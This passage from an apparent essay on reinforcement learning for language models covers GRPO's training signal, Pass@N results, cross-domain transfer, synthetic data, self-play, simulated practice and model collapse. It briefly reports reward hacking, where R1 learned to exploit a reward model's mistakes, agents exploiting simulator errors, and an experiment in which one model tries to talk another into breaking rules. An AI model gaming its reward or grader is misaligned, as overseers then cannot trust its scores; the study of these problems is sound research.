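When all $G$ attempts in a group fail, all the scores equal the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If each attempt has a chance $p$ of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in the group is $1-(1-p)^G$.

| Chance of success per attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
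| 1% | 15% | 47% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6% | 63% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0016% | 0.0064% | 0.1% |

*DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question. At a success chance of 0.1%, about fifteen out of sixteen groups of that size would contain no success and be wasted. When one attempt in 64 succeeds, GRPO gives it an advantage of +7.9 and each failure only −0.13. The success gets this much weight because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this division as a bias towards questions with nearly uniform results. Some researchers leave it out, but then the model learns less from its rare successes.

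The model therefore has to be fairly capable before this training starts. DeepSeek attributes part of R1-Zero's success to its base model, which was pretrained on a lot of mathematics and code and could already produce plausible solutions. Weaker base models gain less. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists a 32-billion-parameter base model as reaching 47.0% on the same AIME through reinforcement learning alone, and 72.6% when DeepSeek trained it on R1's outputs instead. Size isn't the only factor, since MiMo, a 7-billion-parameter model with a different base, reached 56.4% through reinforcement learning.

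*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most require new ways of reasoning also give no training signal. Its remedy is a curriculum, in which progress on some problems brings harder ones within reach. A person who fails a problem can often learn from how the attempt went wrong, but GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward scores a near miss the same as nonsense.

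### How much information a score carries

A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, and less when the result is predictable:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The score supplies one bit of information when the chance of success is 50%, but only 0.011 bits when it is 0.1%, so 64 attempts at 0.1% yield about 0.7 bits in total. The LessWrong essayist estimates that text carries about 4 bits per token. By that estimate, the score for a 10,000-token attempt supplies at most 1/40,000 as much information as the same length of text.

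R1-Zero was trained with 10,400 updates of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. Each correctness score carries at most one bit, so the scores gave the model at most 5.3 million bits, about two thirds of a megabyte. That is very little for such a large improvement in mathematics, which suggests that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed.

Patel sees a benefit in this, because training that changes a model only as much as success requires should damage fewer of its other abilities. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found some support for this by training two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on mathematics. Fine-tuning on another model's solutions made Gemma worse at everything tested outside mathematics, while reinforcement learning had more mixed effects. But reinforcement learning also caused some forgetting. The solutions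 came from a larger Qwen model, which may explain why they harmed Gemma so much more than Qwen.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

To test whether reinforcement learning adds abilities, researchers give the original and trained models many attempts at each problem. Pass@1 is the average success rate on a single attempt, and Pass@N is the share of problems a model solves at least once in $N$ attempts. If training only makes existing solutions more likely, the original model should catch up in Pass@N when $N$ is large.

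Given enough attempts, a model can solve more problems before reinforcement learning than after it. For example, a model with a 5% chance of solving each of two problems has a Pass@1 of 5%, and with 1,024 attempts it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises its chance on one problem to 90% and reduces the other to zero, its Pass@1 rises to 45% but its Pass@1024 falls to 50%.

*DeepSeekMath* reported an early sign of this. Reinforcement learning made the model's most common answer more likely to be right, but didn't increase the number of problems it solved at least once. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that the original model often matched or beat the trained one when both had many attempts at each problem. Cheng and colleagues mostly saw the same pattern, especially in mathematics, where training raised the share of problems solved in one attempt (Pass@1) but lowered the share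 solved at least once in 1,024 attempts (Pass@1024).

They also found exceptions. On BoxNet, a task the original Qwen model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised Qwen's Pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its Pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Gemma's Pass@1024 also rose, but its Pass@1 fell.

Cheng and colleagues used a language model to sort Qwen's solutions to 240 questions, from before and after training, by basic strategy. The average number of strategies per question dropped from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 original attempts compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 later ones used binary search, which is much faster. A strategy that the original model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 attempts in 44% of cases,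 so this doesn't show that training created the strategy.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues, who found that starting Qwen3's answer with a short opening such as "Alright" recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning. The model must therefore already have had the ability that the opening brought out.

By contrast, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training a model on simple steps can give it new abilities to combine them. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will finish the task with probability $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%. If practice raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, that probability rises to $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. This could be described as sharpening ten old skills, though a user would see a model that can now do a task it almost always failed before.

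Pass@1 matters more than Pass@1024 for practical work, because someone who needs a contract doesn't want to search a thousand drafts for the one good one. The loss of rare strategies matters more for research, where an unusual idea may be the only one that works.

### The bet on breadth

Even if reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model can already do, Amodei doesn't think developers need to train it separately for every job. He told Patel that reinforcement learning started with narrow tasks such as mathematics contests, moved on to code, and is now spreading to many other tasks. He expects this variety to make models generalise, as broader text did in the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

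The practice takes place in environments, which are simulated settings where a model acts and software scores the result. Patel asked why companies build environments to teach models particular tools, such as Slack, if models will soon learn such things by themselves. In his December 2025 essay, he quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the industry to the expert systems of earlier decades. Companies used to pay experts to write down their reasoning as rules, and now pay them for examples of it.

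We can't tell who is right from the fact that these environments exist, because developers would build them for variety if they expected generalisation, and to cover the valuable skills one by one if they didn't. It may also be cheaper to teach a model to use a browser once than to have every customer teach it again. Patel accepts this for common tools, but thinks people underestimate how many skills are particular to one company. A more informative test would be whether a model gets better at software for which nobody has built an environment.

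Some companies could afford a wide variety of training environments. Greenblatt (2025), in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, calculates that a billion dollars would buy a million environments at \$1,000 each, and he puts OpenAI's total spending in 2025 at perhaps \$30 billion. He guesses that a model makes 100 to 1,000 attempts at a hard software task, at 10 cents to a dollar each, so the computing would cost \$10 to \$1,000 per task. He expects better environments to be an important source of progress but doubts they will speed it up, because developers have been improving them all along, so past trends already include the effect.

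The returns are less certain. Amodei told Patel that performance on a wide range of tasks rises log-linearly with the length of training, so each tenfold increase in length adds about the same number of points. Patel also reports an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, based on OpenAI's published charts, that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more computing to match the gain from one GPT generation to the next. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to early training and used them to predict the rest, but the accuracy of the predictions depended on the training mixture and the kind of test.

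The weak form of the substitution view needs much less generalisation. *The data black hole at the center of AI* points out that many office tasks are common enough to train for directly. Even very inefficient training can be worth its cost, because that cost is spread over billions of sessions. How far such training can substitute for online learning depends on how much of each job consists of common tasks.

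### Checking a task and replaying it

Patel argues that a model can practise a task effectively only if the task is easy to replay as well as easy to check. Programming meets both conditions. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a repository with a missing feature, let them all try to add it, and score them with the same tests. An order from an online shop is also easy to check, but a developer can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can instead build imitations of shops, email programs and other applications, but this still takes a lot of human labour.

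Patel thinks this helps to explain why models have improved more slowly at computer use (operating software through its screen, mouse and keyboard) than at mathematics or programming. He gives no test scores to show that progress has been slow, and he mentions other possible causes, including a shortage of good visual material in pretraining and the number of tokens that video takes up. He expects rapid progress once models can build accurate copies of applications themselves. So even if he is right about the cause, engineers can probably remove it.

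DeepSeek's results provide clearer evidence that replaying matters. The company did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took too long to evaluate. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, compared with 39.2% for V3, which shares its base model but lacks this kind of reasoning training. On the software issues in SWE-bench Verified, R1 scored only 49.2%, compared with V3's 42.0%. But a later model, GPT 5.6 Sol, fixed 84% of these issues in 2026 tests by Belcak and colleagues, though it may have seen some of them in training.

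Engineers can't do the same for an election. Patel asks what environment could make a model as good at politics as Lyndon Johnson, or at building a rocket company as Elon Musk. Starting a business, winning court cases and running a campaign all involve other people, and the results may take months or years. Nobody can go back and change one decision to see whether it mattered.

GRPO can't learn from a single campaign, because in a group of one the average equals the attempt's own score and the advantage is zero. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict the score, so an unexpected win still produces a positive advantage. But that network needs experience of many campaigns before its predictions are useful, and even then PPO has to divide credit or blame for the result of a two-year campaign among thousands of decisions.

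Training would still take too long if more campaigns ran in parallel, because each round of sampling uses the model updated by the previous rounds. R1-Zero's 10,400 updates came from 650 such rounds, which would take 650 years if each round took a year.

A model could practise parts of these jobs, for example by drafting arguments for old court cases and predicting how the judges ruled, though the records wouldn't show how the judges would have ruled on a different argument. People can't replay elections either. Johnson hadn't run a thousand Senate campaigns before he won in 1948, so he must have learned efficiently from a few, or carried over skills from other experience. Patel concludes that models need to become more sample-efficient, while those betting on breadth expect carrying skills over to be enough.

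### What carries over between domains

Several studies have trained models in one domain and tested them in others. One of the more encouraging results comes from *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of automatically checked tasks. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on games improved its results by 21.8% on algebra and 13.1% on cognition tasks, even though it did poorly on the games.

Other studies found that transfer depends on the domain. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), training in other domains made models noticeably better at mathematics, code and science, but helped little with logic, simulation and tables of data. The paper's explanation is that pretraining had covered mathematics, code and science thoroughly, so almost any further training brought that knowledge out. Even in those three domains, the gains were mostly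 on easier tests and were much smaller on competition problems.

*Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on mathematics helped with puzzles but often made models worse at coding. Training on code improved an instruction-tuned model in most other domains, but it often made a base model worse in them, partly because the base model picked up rigid formatting habits that made its answers hard to extract.

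*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) compared how training in each domain changes a model's weights. The changes from mathematics and code conflicted with those from almost every other domain, and most strongly with each other, while the changes from working with tables also helped with science, logic and simulation. The proposed explanation is that the Qwen3 models had already learned so much mathematics and code in pretraining that further training only refined specialised skills. If so, the two subjects in which developers can most easily check answers may be poor choices for teaching general problem-solving, at least to models that are already good at them.

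How far training generalises also depends on the model. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, and on many tests outside mathematics one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but didn't help on every test.

They explain this with a simplified mathematical model in which training removes some strategies and keeps the original relative preferences among the rest. Suppose a model would use guess-and-check on 50% of attempts, algebra on 30% and exhaustive search on 20%, and practice rewards algebra and search equally but not guess-and-check. After long enough training, it uses algebra 60% of the time and search 40%. If it carries out each strategy correctly, its success rate rises from 20% to 40% on a new task that only search can solve, but falls from 50% to zero on one that only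 guess-and-check can solve. Whether training transfers therefore depends on which strategies the new task needs, and one can't infer that from an improvement in mathematics.

These studies mostly deal with single questions, but in practice a model has to take actions and respond to what happens. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents in one environment and tested them in others that required different background knowledge and actions. In unfamiliar environments, the 3-billion-parameter model gained 3.3 points on average and the 7-billion-parameter model gained 3.4, far less than in the environments they were trained in, and performance sometimes fell.

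*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that agents transferred better to other tasks after training in environments that gave them more information and required more planning. Reasoning step by step during training didn't always improve performance on the tasks they trained on, but it was important for preserving performance on others.

These results count against the idea that practice in one or two domains produces a general problem-solver. They are weaker evidence about Amodei's bet, since by his own comparison, training on mathematics alone is like training GPT-1 on fiction. The models were also small, and gains at this scale can be unreliable. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning and found that most showed no significant improvement, even in mathematics. A proper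 test of the bet would hold back a set of unfamiliar environments and measure how performance on them changes as the number of training environments grows from ten to thousands.

### Longer tasks and tasks without a clear score

There is less evidence about transfer from short tasks to long ones. Patel doubts that practice on short tasks prepares a model for long projects. He bases this on Amodei's remark that a model trained on short contexts may do worse when it has to use long ones, but admits he may be reading too much into it. Amodei was talking about the length of the input, and an agent could work on a project for weeks using only short notes.

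R1-Zero offers limited evidence about longer tasks. After 8,200 updates, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to about 65,000 tokens, and the length and accuracy of the model's solutions rose sharply. The old limit may have cut off some good solutions. Either way, the model was still solving single problems, which is far from running a project for months.

Amodei is more definite about tasks that can't be checked automatically. He told Patel that models already show "substantial generalization" from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones, but gave no figures. His remaining doubt is also about uncheckable tasks. He is confident that models will handle programming from start to finish within a year or two, but slightly less sure that they will plan a mission to Mars, make a discovery like CRISPR or write a good novel.

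DeepSeek published scores from before and after each stage of R1's training, so we can see how training on checkable tasks affected performance on other tasks. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard use a language model to judge answers to open-ended requests.

| Test | Before reasoning practice | After reasoning practice | Before final stage | After final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
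| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The reasoning practice improved the model's mathematics and programming but had little consistent effect on its open-ended answers. These improved much more in the final stage, when DeepSeek also rewarded answers that a second model rated as helpful. The second model was trained on examples of better and worse replies that DeepSeek had produced using the ArenaHard benchmark's own prompt format, so some of the gain may not reflect better answers.

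DeepSeek used this kind of reward only for the last 400 of 1,700 updates, because with more training the model learned to exploit the second model's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* describes tasks without a reliable grader, such as writing, as an open problem for scaling up reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and developers have since trained models on a much wider range of tasks, so Amodei may have seen more transfer than DeepSeek did. A developer could provide better evidence by training a model only on a wide range of checkable tasks, then having people judge memos, plans and fiction it wrote before and after that training, without knowing which version wrote them.

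## Generating data and simulated practice from little experience

Training before release can't cover everything a job requires. A model may have practised on thousands of videos and still lack information about what a particular host thought of last week's episode. Such information becomes available only on the job, a little at a time. Supporters of the substitution view hope to make up for the shortage by using computing power to turn each real observation into many training examples.

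Suppose a skill normally takes $T$ real examples to learn, and from each real example a developer can generate material worth $m$ more. The number of real observations needed is then

$$R = \frac{T}{1+m}.$$

A learner can therefore be very inefficient per training example and still be efficient per real observation. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, says that efficiency per real observation is the relevant measure for learning a job. But $m$ measures the value of the generated material, and a thousand paraphrases of one remark may be worth almost nothing. To cancel even the lower end of Patel's estimated gap between models and people, $m$ would have to be about 50,000.

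### Rewriting a small library

A model usually has to be trained on a fact in hundreds or thousands of different forms to store it in its weights, but a company's own documents may state the fact only once. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to generate more varied text from 265 articles and short books, which totaled 1.3 million tokens.

EntiGraph uses GPT-4 Turbo to list the people, places and ideas in a document. The model then takes pairs and triples from the list and writes a text about how the items in each group are related in that document. A list of 30 items has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, so even a short article can produce a lot of text. The collection grew to 455 million tokens, 350 times its original size.

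Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on a mix of these texts and ordinary web text, then asked it 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the originals. Random guessing would get 25% of them right.

| Model | Accuracy without the originals | Accuracy with the originals available |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.5% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3 8B trained on the generated texts | 56.2% | 62.6% |
| GPT-4 | 51.3% | 86.1% |

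Training on the original texts alone made Llama slightly worse, and paraphrases helped much less than EntiGraph's texts. So repeating the same content didn't replace variety.

The training gave the model 80% of the improvement that it got from searching the originals. That is impressive for knowledge held entirely in the weights, but search still did better and needed no training. A company would have little reason to train a model this way for a job that mostly requires looking up facts. The case for training is stronger when a judgement depends on many facts at once.

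It may seem odd that rewriting helps at all, since it adds no facts. Yang and colleagues explain it with a simple model of learning. Suppose one passage connects A with B and another connects B with C. Training on the passages teaches those two connections but not the one between A and C, and a generated text can spell that one out. They derive a curve for the share of connections the model knows after $t$ rounds of rewriting:

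$$\text{Acc}(t) \approx p + C\Big(1-\sum_k \mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\Big)$$

Here $p$ is the share that the source states outright, and $C$ limits how much more the model can gain by following chains of stated connections. Some connections are easier to reach than others, so they are grouped by type. $\mu(k)$ is the share of type $k$, and $a_k$ is the chance that one round supplies a given connection of that type. The curve rises quickly, then slowly, and levels off once the generator has written out everything that follows from the books, because more rewriting then adds nothing. It fitted the measured results closely, although accuracy was still rising at 455 million tokens.

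GPT-4 Turbo was also a much stronger model than the Llama model trained on its texts. Llama scored higher than GPT-4 did without the texts, so its gains can't have come only from information already in GPT-4. But the experiment didn't show that a model can generate equally good training text for itself. There is some evidence that it can. Lampinen and colleagues got better results from fine-tuning when a model first wrote out the implications of the facts. In a 2025 follow-up called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, Yang and other researchers trained the generator on pairs of related documents from the pretraining corpus itself. Models with 3 and 6 billion parameters got up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much distinct text would have given.

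### Self-play under known rules

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, learned without any human games. Its network looks at a position $s$, gives each legal move $a$ a probability $P(s,a)$, and estimates who will win. Before moving, the program explores possible continuations. At each position it follows the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

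$Q$ is the average result of the continuations tried so far, $N$ is how many times the search has tried a move, and $c$ controls how much it explores. The second term favours moves the search has rarely tried, as in the UCB rule for slot machines.

The search usually finds better moves than the network would pick on its own, so training adjusts the network to prefer the moves that the search tried most. Training also teaches the network to predict the winner. The improved network then guides the next search, and the process repeats.

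*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) puts AlphaZero's training at 21 million games. A professional who played five games a day would need about 11,500 years to play that many. AlphaZero learned very inefficiently from each game, but it needed no real observations because all the games were simulated.

AlphaZero did not need real observations because the rules of chess determine the result of every move and who has won. Few jobs have such rules, though programming comes fairly close.

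### Practice inside a learned model

Ye and colleagues built EfficientZero for games whose rules the program must discover. It gets 100,000 real moves in each Atari game, or about two hours of play. One network turns the screen into a list of numbers called the state. Another predicts the next state and the points that an action will lead to. EfficientZero then searches through predicted states much as AlphaZero searches through legal positions.

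Patel describes EfficientZero as playing dozens of simulated games in its head for each real step. In fact it runs 50 short simulations before each move, and each simulation adds only one new imagined position. But the program also returns to its old games during training and searches them again with its latest networks, which takes far more simulation. It makes 120,000 updates with 256 examples each and searches again for 99% of them. Counting just one search per example, that comes to

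$$120{,}000 \times 256 \times 0.99 \times 50 \approx 1.5 \text{ billion}$$

imagined moves, or 15,000 for each real one.

EfficientZero learned each of 26 games from about two hours of real play. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a person with about two hours of practice scores 100%, it reached a mean of 194% and a median of 109%. The older deep Q network got similar results (220% and 96%) from 500 times as much real play. Planning in a learned model doesn't explain all of this reduction in real play, since another agent, SPR, reached a mean of 70% and a median of 42% from the same two hours without such planning.

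The average also includes some very low scores. EfficientZero beat the person in 14 games, including Asterix, where it scored 25,558 against 8,503, but in Private Eye it scored 97 against 69,571. Its 2024 successor, EfficientZero V2, raised the overall average to 243% but still scored only about 100 in Private Eye. Points are rare in that game, and an agent that hasn't found any has nothing useful to rehearse, while a person already has some idea of what a detective should look for.

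Byrnes objects to leaving simulated games out when comparing learners. Suppose AlphaZero needed only 100 games against an outside simulator to work out the rules, then simulated the other 39,999,900 itself. Byrnes would find that interesting but would still think the total of 40 million was essential to understanding AlphaZero. (His total is higher than Ye and colleagues' figure, perhaps because AlphaZero trained separately for each type of game.) He adds, as he does about repeated text, that people can't rehearse on this scale without missing fresh experience. Another reader asked whether people might run much faster simulations unconsciously, but Byrnes didn't find that plausible.

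He is right about the comparison. EfficientZero doesn't show that a machine learns the way a person does, or with as little total practice. But the substitution view only requires the machine to acquire the skill from the available experience at an acceptable cost.

The cost of computing could be a problem, though. EfficientZero takes seven hours on four graphics chips to learn from two hours of play, even though its networks are tiny. If a model practises one company's work, that company may have to pay for all the practice, as it would for a cache of its own history.

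Simulated practice can also teach longer tasks, such as obtaining diamonds in the game Minecraft, which takes thousands of actions in sequence. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap's Dreamer 4 (2025) learned a simulator of the game from 2,500 hours of recorded play. An agent that practised entirely inside the simulator became the first to obtain diamonds without any contact with the real game during training. However, a new employee starts without 2,500 hours of recordings of other people doing the same job.

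### Dreaming about a user's work

Patel proposes something similar for ordinary work and calls it dreaming. Users of a coding tool can already ask for compaction when a conversation gets long, and Patel suggests they could give a dream command instead. The model would use a lot of computing power to build practice environments that resemble the user's work, try different approaches there, and change its weights to favour the ones that succeeded. Patel thinks this could become a fourth way to improve models with computing power, alongside pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. He also calls it speculative, because a workplace is much harder to simulate than a board game.

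An AI editor could use the host's past comments to build a model of the host's preferences, cut old recordings in many different ways, and train on the versions the model scored highest. This could provide years of practice overnight. Whether the practice would be useful depends on how closely the model's scores match the host's own judgments.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) tested parts of this idea by training two language models to predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions in seven domains. The models learned from recorded interactions, then from examples of reasoning about what happens next, and finally from rewards for accurate simulation. Agents that practised with these simulators improved more than agents trained only in real environments.

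That supports using simulated practice, but it doesn't yet show that a little experience is enough to build the simulator. *Qwen-AgentWorld* trained its simulator on more than 10 million recorded interactions with real environments. A worker who finished ten tasks a day would need about 2,700 years to produce as many. A dreaming model would have to start with a general simulator of this kind and adapt it to one workplace using a few weeks of records. Many customers could at least share the cost of the general simulator.

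*EnvACE* (2026) comes closer to dreaming because it has no separate simulator. The same model takes an action and then writes the response it expects from the environment. Training rewards it for completing the task, which improves both its actions and its imagined responses. The model also did better when it could rehearse this way while working on a test task. The method still needs a way to tell whether the task succeeded, which an editor often lacks.

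Self-driving cars give some idea of how far simulation reduces the need for real experience. Waymo trains its driving system on billions of miles in a learned simulator, and Tesla also uses one. Both companies have also accumulated an enormous number of real miles. Some of those miles come from safety testing and ordinary commercial use, so the total doesn't measure how much real driving the systems need for learning. But the simulators were built from a great deal of recorded driving, and neither company has shown that a few dozen hours would be enough.

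### What practice can't discover

There is a mathematical limit on what a model can learn from data it generates itself. Let $Z$ be something unknown, such as the host's taste, let $X$ be everything the model has to go on, and let $Y$ be the practice material it makes from $X$. The data-processing inequality states that

$$I(Z;Y) \le I(Z;X),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. However many imaginary conversations the model has with the host, together they can't contain more information about the host than the model's existing knowledge and records do.

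Practice can still be useful, because models fail to use much of the information they have. The rules of Go already determine which moves are best, but finding them takes an enormous amount of computation. Anything the existing information doesn't determine has to come from outside.

| System | Real experience | Generated experience | What corrects mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntiGraph | 1.3 million tokens | 455 million tokens | The source documents |
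| AlphaZero | None, only the rules | 21 million games | The rules, which decide the winner |
| EfficientZero | 100,000 moves per game | At least 1.5 billion imagined moves | Real screens and points |
| Dreaming, for a video editor | Months of edits and comments | As much as the company can afford | The host's reaction to new edits |

Generated data can also teach general habits without containing any facts about the world. Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on patterns made by cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. Each sequence followed a different random rule, so the model had to work out the rule to predict what came next. After 160 million tokens of these patterns, it learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than a model starting from scratch. It also did better than a model that had started with 1.6 billion tokens of web text. This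 practice may make a model better at learning on the job, but it can't teach the model the facts a particular job requires.

An agent can also learn false things from a simulator. Small errors add up over a long sequence. If each predicted step has a 99% chance of being right, a 100-step prediction will be entirely right only 37% of the time. Training makes this worse because it reinforces whatever earns a reward, so the agent may learn actions that work only because of a mistake in the simulator. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists this kind of overfitting among the field's remaining difficulties and describes efforts to build simulators that estimate how uncertain their own predictions are.

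EfficientZero shows how important it is to check a simulator against reality. During training, the program compares each state it predicts with the state it computes from the real next screen. This comparison gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step, while the game's points give it only one. When Ye and colleagues removed the comparison, the average score fell from 194% to 88% and the median from 109% to 34%.

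An imitation host is harder to check. Suppose the real host complained about one long pause, and the model inferred that he hates all pauses. A thousand practice edits would teach it to remove every pause, because the imitation host would approve each time. Showing the real host a few edits would probably expose the mistake. Simulated practice therefore has to alternate with real work, and it helps most where real feedback is quick.

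### When models learn from their own output

Mistakes can also build up when each new model trains on text from the one before it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as generative models getting worse as successive generations train on more and more synthetic data. Their output often becomes less varied too.

A simple example shows how variety disappears. Take $n$ measurements from a bell curve, estimate its mean and variance by maximum likelihood, draw $n$ new values from the estimated curve, and repeat using only the new values. Each sample tends to miss some of the extremes, so the expected variance after $t$ rounds is

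$$\sigma^2\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)^t.$$

With 100 values per round, 37% of the original variance is left after 100 rounds, and less than 1% after 500. For a language model, the extremes would correspond to rare facts and unusual ways of writing.

Keeping the real data changes the result. Consider just the error in estimating the mean, and suppose the spread is known. Each sample of $n$ values adds an independent error with variance $\sigma^2/n$. If each round throws away the earlier data, these errors add up without limit. If it keeps the real sample and everything generated since, the $k$th sample makes up only $1/k$ of the total, and the variance of the error is

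$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big(1+\frac14+\frac19+\cdots+\frac1{k^2}\Big) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n} \approx 1.64\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) shows that the error stops growing even though the share of real data shrinks towards zero.

Researchers have nevertheless drawn opposite conclusions about mixing. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that accumulating real and synthetic data avoids collapse. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) found that collapse generally persists in a mixture unless the synthetic share becomes vanishingly small, and that it can be worse in larger models. *Position* (2025) points out that much of the disagreement is over what counts as collapse. In the example above, the error never grows out of control, so by one standard there is no collapse. By a stricter standard the synthetic data did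 harm, because the error is up to 64% larger than with the real data alone.

Accumulation doesn't always prevent collapse either. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that it can when the models meet certain mathematical conditions, but that other models can still collapse severely. These results mostly concern unfiltered data. Tests can reject bad code before it is used for training, and EntiGraph's generator was given the source document every time it produced text.

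A model that learns on the job should be able to meet the main condition, because new real records arrive every week and storing the old ones is cheap. The danger is greater if the model builds each week's simulator from data generated by the previous week's simulator, or trains on so much generated material that the real comments have little effect. A checker doesn't fully preserve variety, since reinforcement learning on correct answers can also make a model stop using rare strategies.

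### Techniques that nobody has written about

Generating data gets harder when people have written little about a subject. Forethought discusses two problems that would arise if AI systems took over AI research and moved beyond what people know.

It calls one of them the paradigm tax. Models understand the transformer well because they trained on millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs about it, as well as the original paper. When an AI system invents a replacement, no such collection will exist. Adding a few AI-written papers to the next model's training data won't help much, for the same reason that Llama learned nothing useful from the raw books. The AI researchers' own discoveries could therefore make them less competent.

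The other difficulty is data quality. Developers now improve their data partly by collecting the work of experts. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Once AI models are better than the experts, they will have nobody to copy and will have to produce better examples themselves.

Forethought thinks AI companies can handle both problems. AI systems could write a large and varied set of examples showing a new technique in use, and companies could also improve training methods or in-context learning. Once these methods work for material that people never wrote about, they should work for later techniques too. To raise data quality, a model could spend a long time on a problem and then train to produce the same answer quickly. Models could also set themselves harder tasks, since posing a problem and checking the answer is often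 easier than solving it. Forethought expects both problems to slow progress but not to stop it from accelerating. It notes that the second problem, data quality, may be small because data in many areas is already close to the best human quality.

AlphaZero is a good precedent for exceeding human quality, because its search finds better moves than its network does alone, and the network then learns from them. EntiGraph is a weaker precedent for handling the paradigm tax. Its generator was a strong model writing about ordinary articles, whereas a model explaining a new technique may not understand it properly yet. Byrnes would expect such a model to write confused explanations and then train on them. But AI researchers would have an important advantage over his imagined student of linear algebra, because they could run experiments to see which explanations led to correct predictions.

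How quickly they could do this depends on the subject. A data centre can test in minutes whether new code runs faster, so the model can practise with real results. Research taste, one of the areas where Forethought says data is scarce, is much slower to check. A model can reason at length about which project to pursue, but finding out whether it chose well may take months of experiments.

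## Updating weights from experience after deployment

Practice, real or simulated, helps a model later only if something stores what it learned. Notes and long contexts store it outside the weights. The alternative is to keep training the weights after release. Patel estimates that laboratories use 30 to 50% of their computing power to run models for users. He calls this a waste because it does almost nothing to improve the models, even though only real use reveals what each organisation needs and which mistakes the models tend to make there.

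### Why a transcript makes a poor lesson

The simplest method would be to fine-tune the model every night to predict the transcript of the day's work. Patel objects that people get better at a job by keeping a few insights, not by memorising everything that happened. Suppose a day of editing produces 30,000 tokens, including a 15-token remark that the host hates jump cuts. Training counts every token equally, so the remark makes up only 0.05% of what the model is trained to predict. If the transcript includes the model's rejected drafts, training also makes the model more likely to write them again.

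One transcript is also very little data. Llama learned nothing useful from 265 articles and books until EntiGraph had rewritten them in many forms.

Repeating the lesson until it sticks risks catastrophic forgetting, because a network uses the same weights for many abilities. A small training step that reduces the loss on new material changes the loss on old material by about

$$\Delta \ell_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{old}}\cdot\nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{new}}.$$

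Training on a new lesson also helps with the old material if the gradients for the two point in similar directions, but raises the old loss if they point in opposite directions. Pretraining mixes many subjects, so later batches can repair this damage, but a night of training on one company's work includes no such batches. Developers can mix in old examples, but each update then takes more compute. Transformer contrasts this with the brain, where the hippocampus quickly stores new memories in patterns that overlap very little, while the neocortex learns more slowly.

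*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin et al., 2026) measured forgetting in a model that kept learning during use. Qwen3-8B had to follow complicated rules while another model, which adapted as Qwen improved, tried to talk it into breaking them. Qwen went through 100 scenarios in five groups of 20, and after each group the researchers tested it on all five. They measured forgetting as the drop from Qwen's best score on a group to its score at the end, averaged over the first four groups.

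| Method | Success on groups not yet reached | Forgetting, in points | Final success on all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | not given | not given | 27.2% |
| Earlier examples in context | 28.3% | 8.9 | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ (reinforcement learning) | 37.0% | 8.3 | 43.9% |
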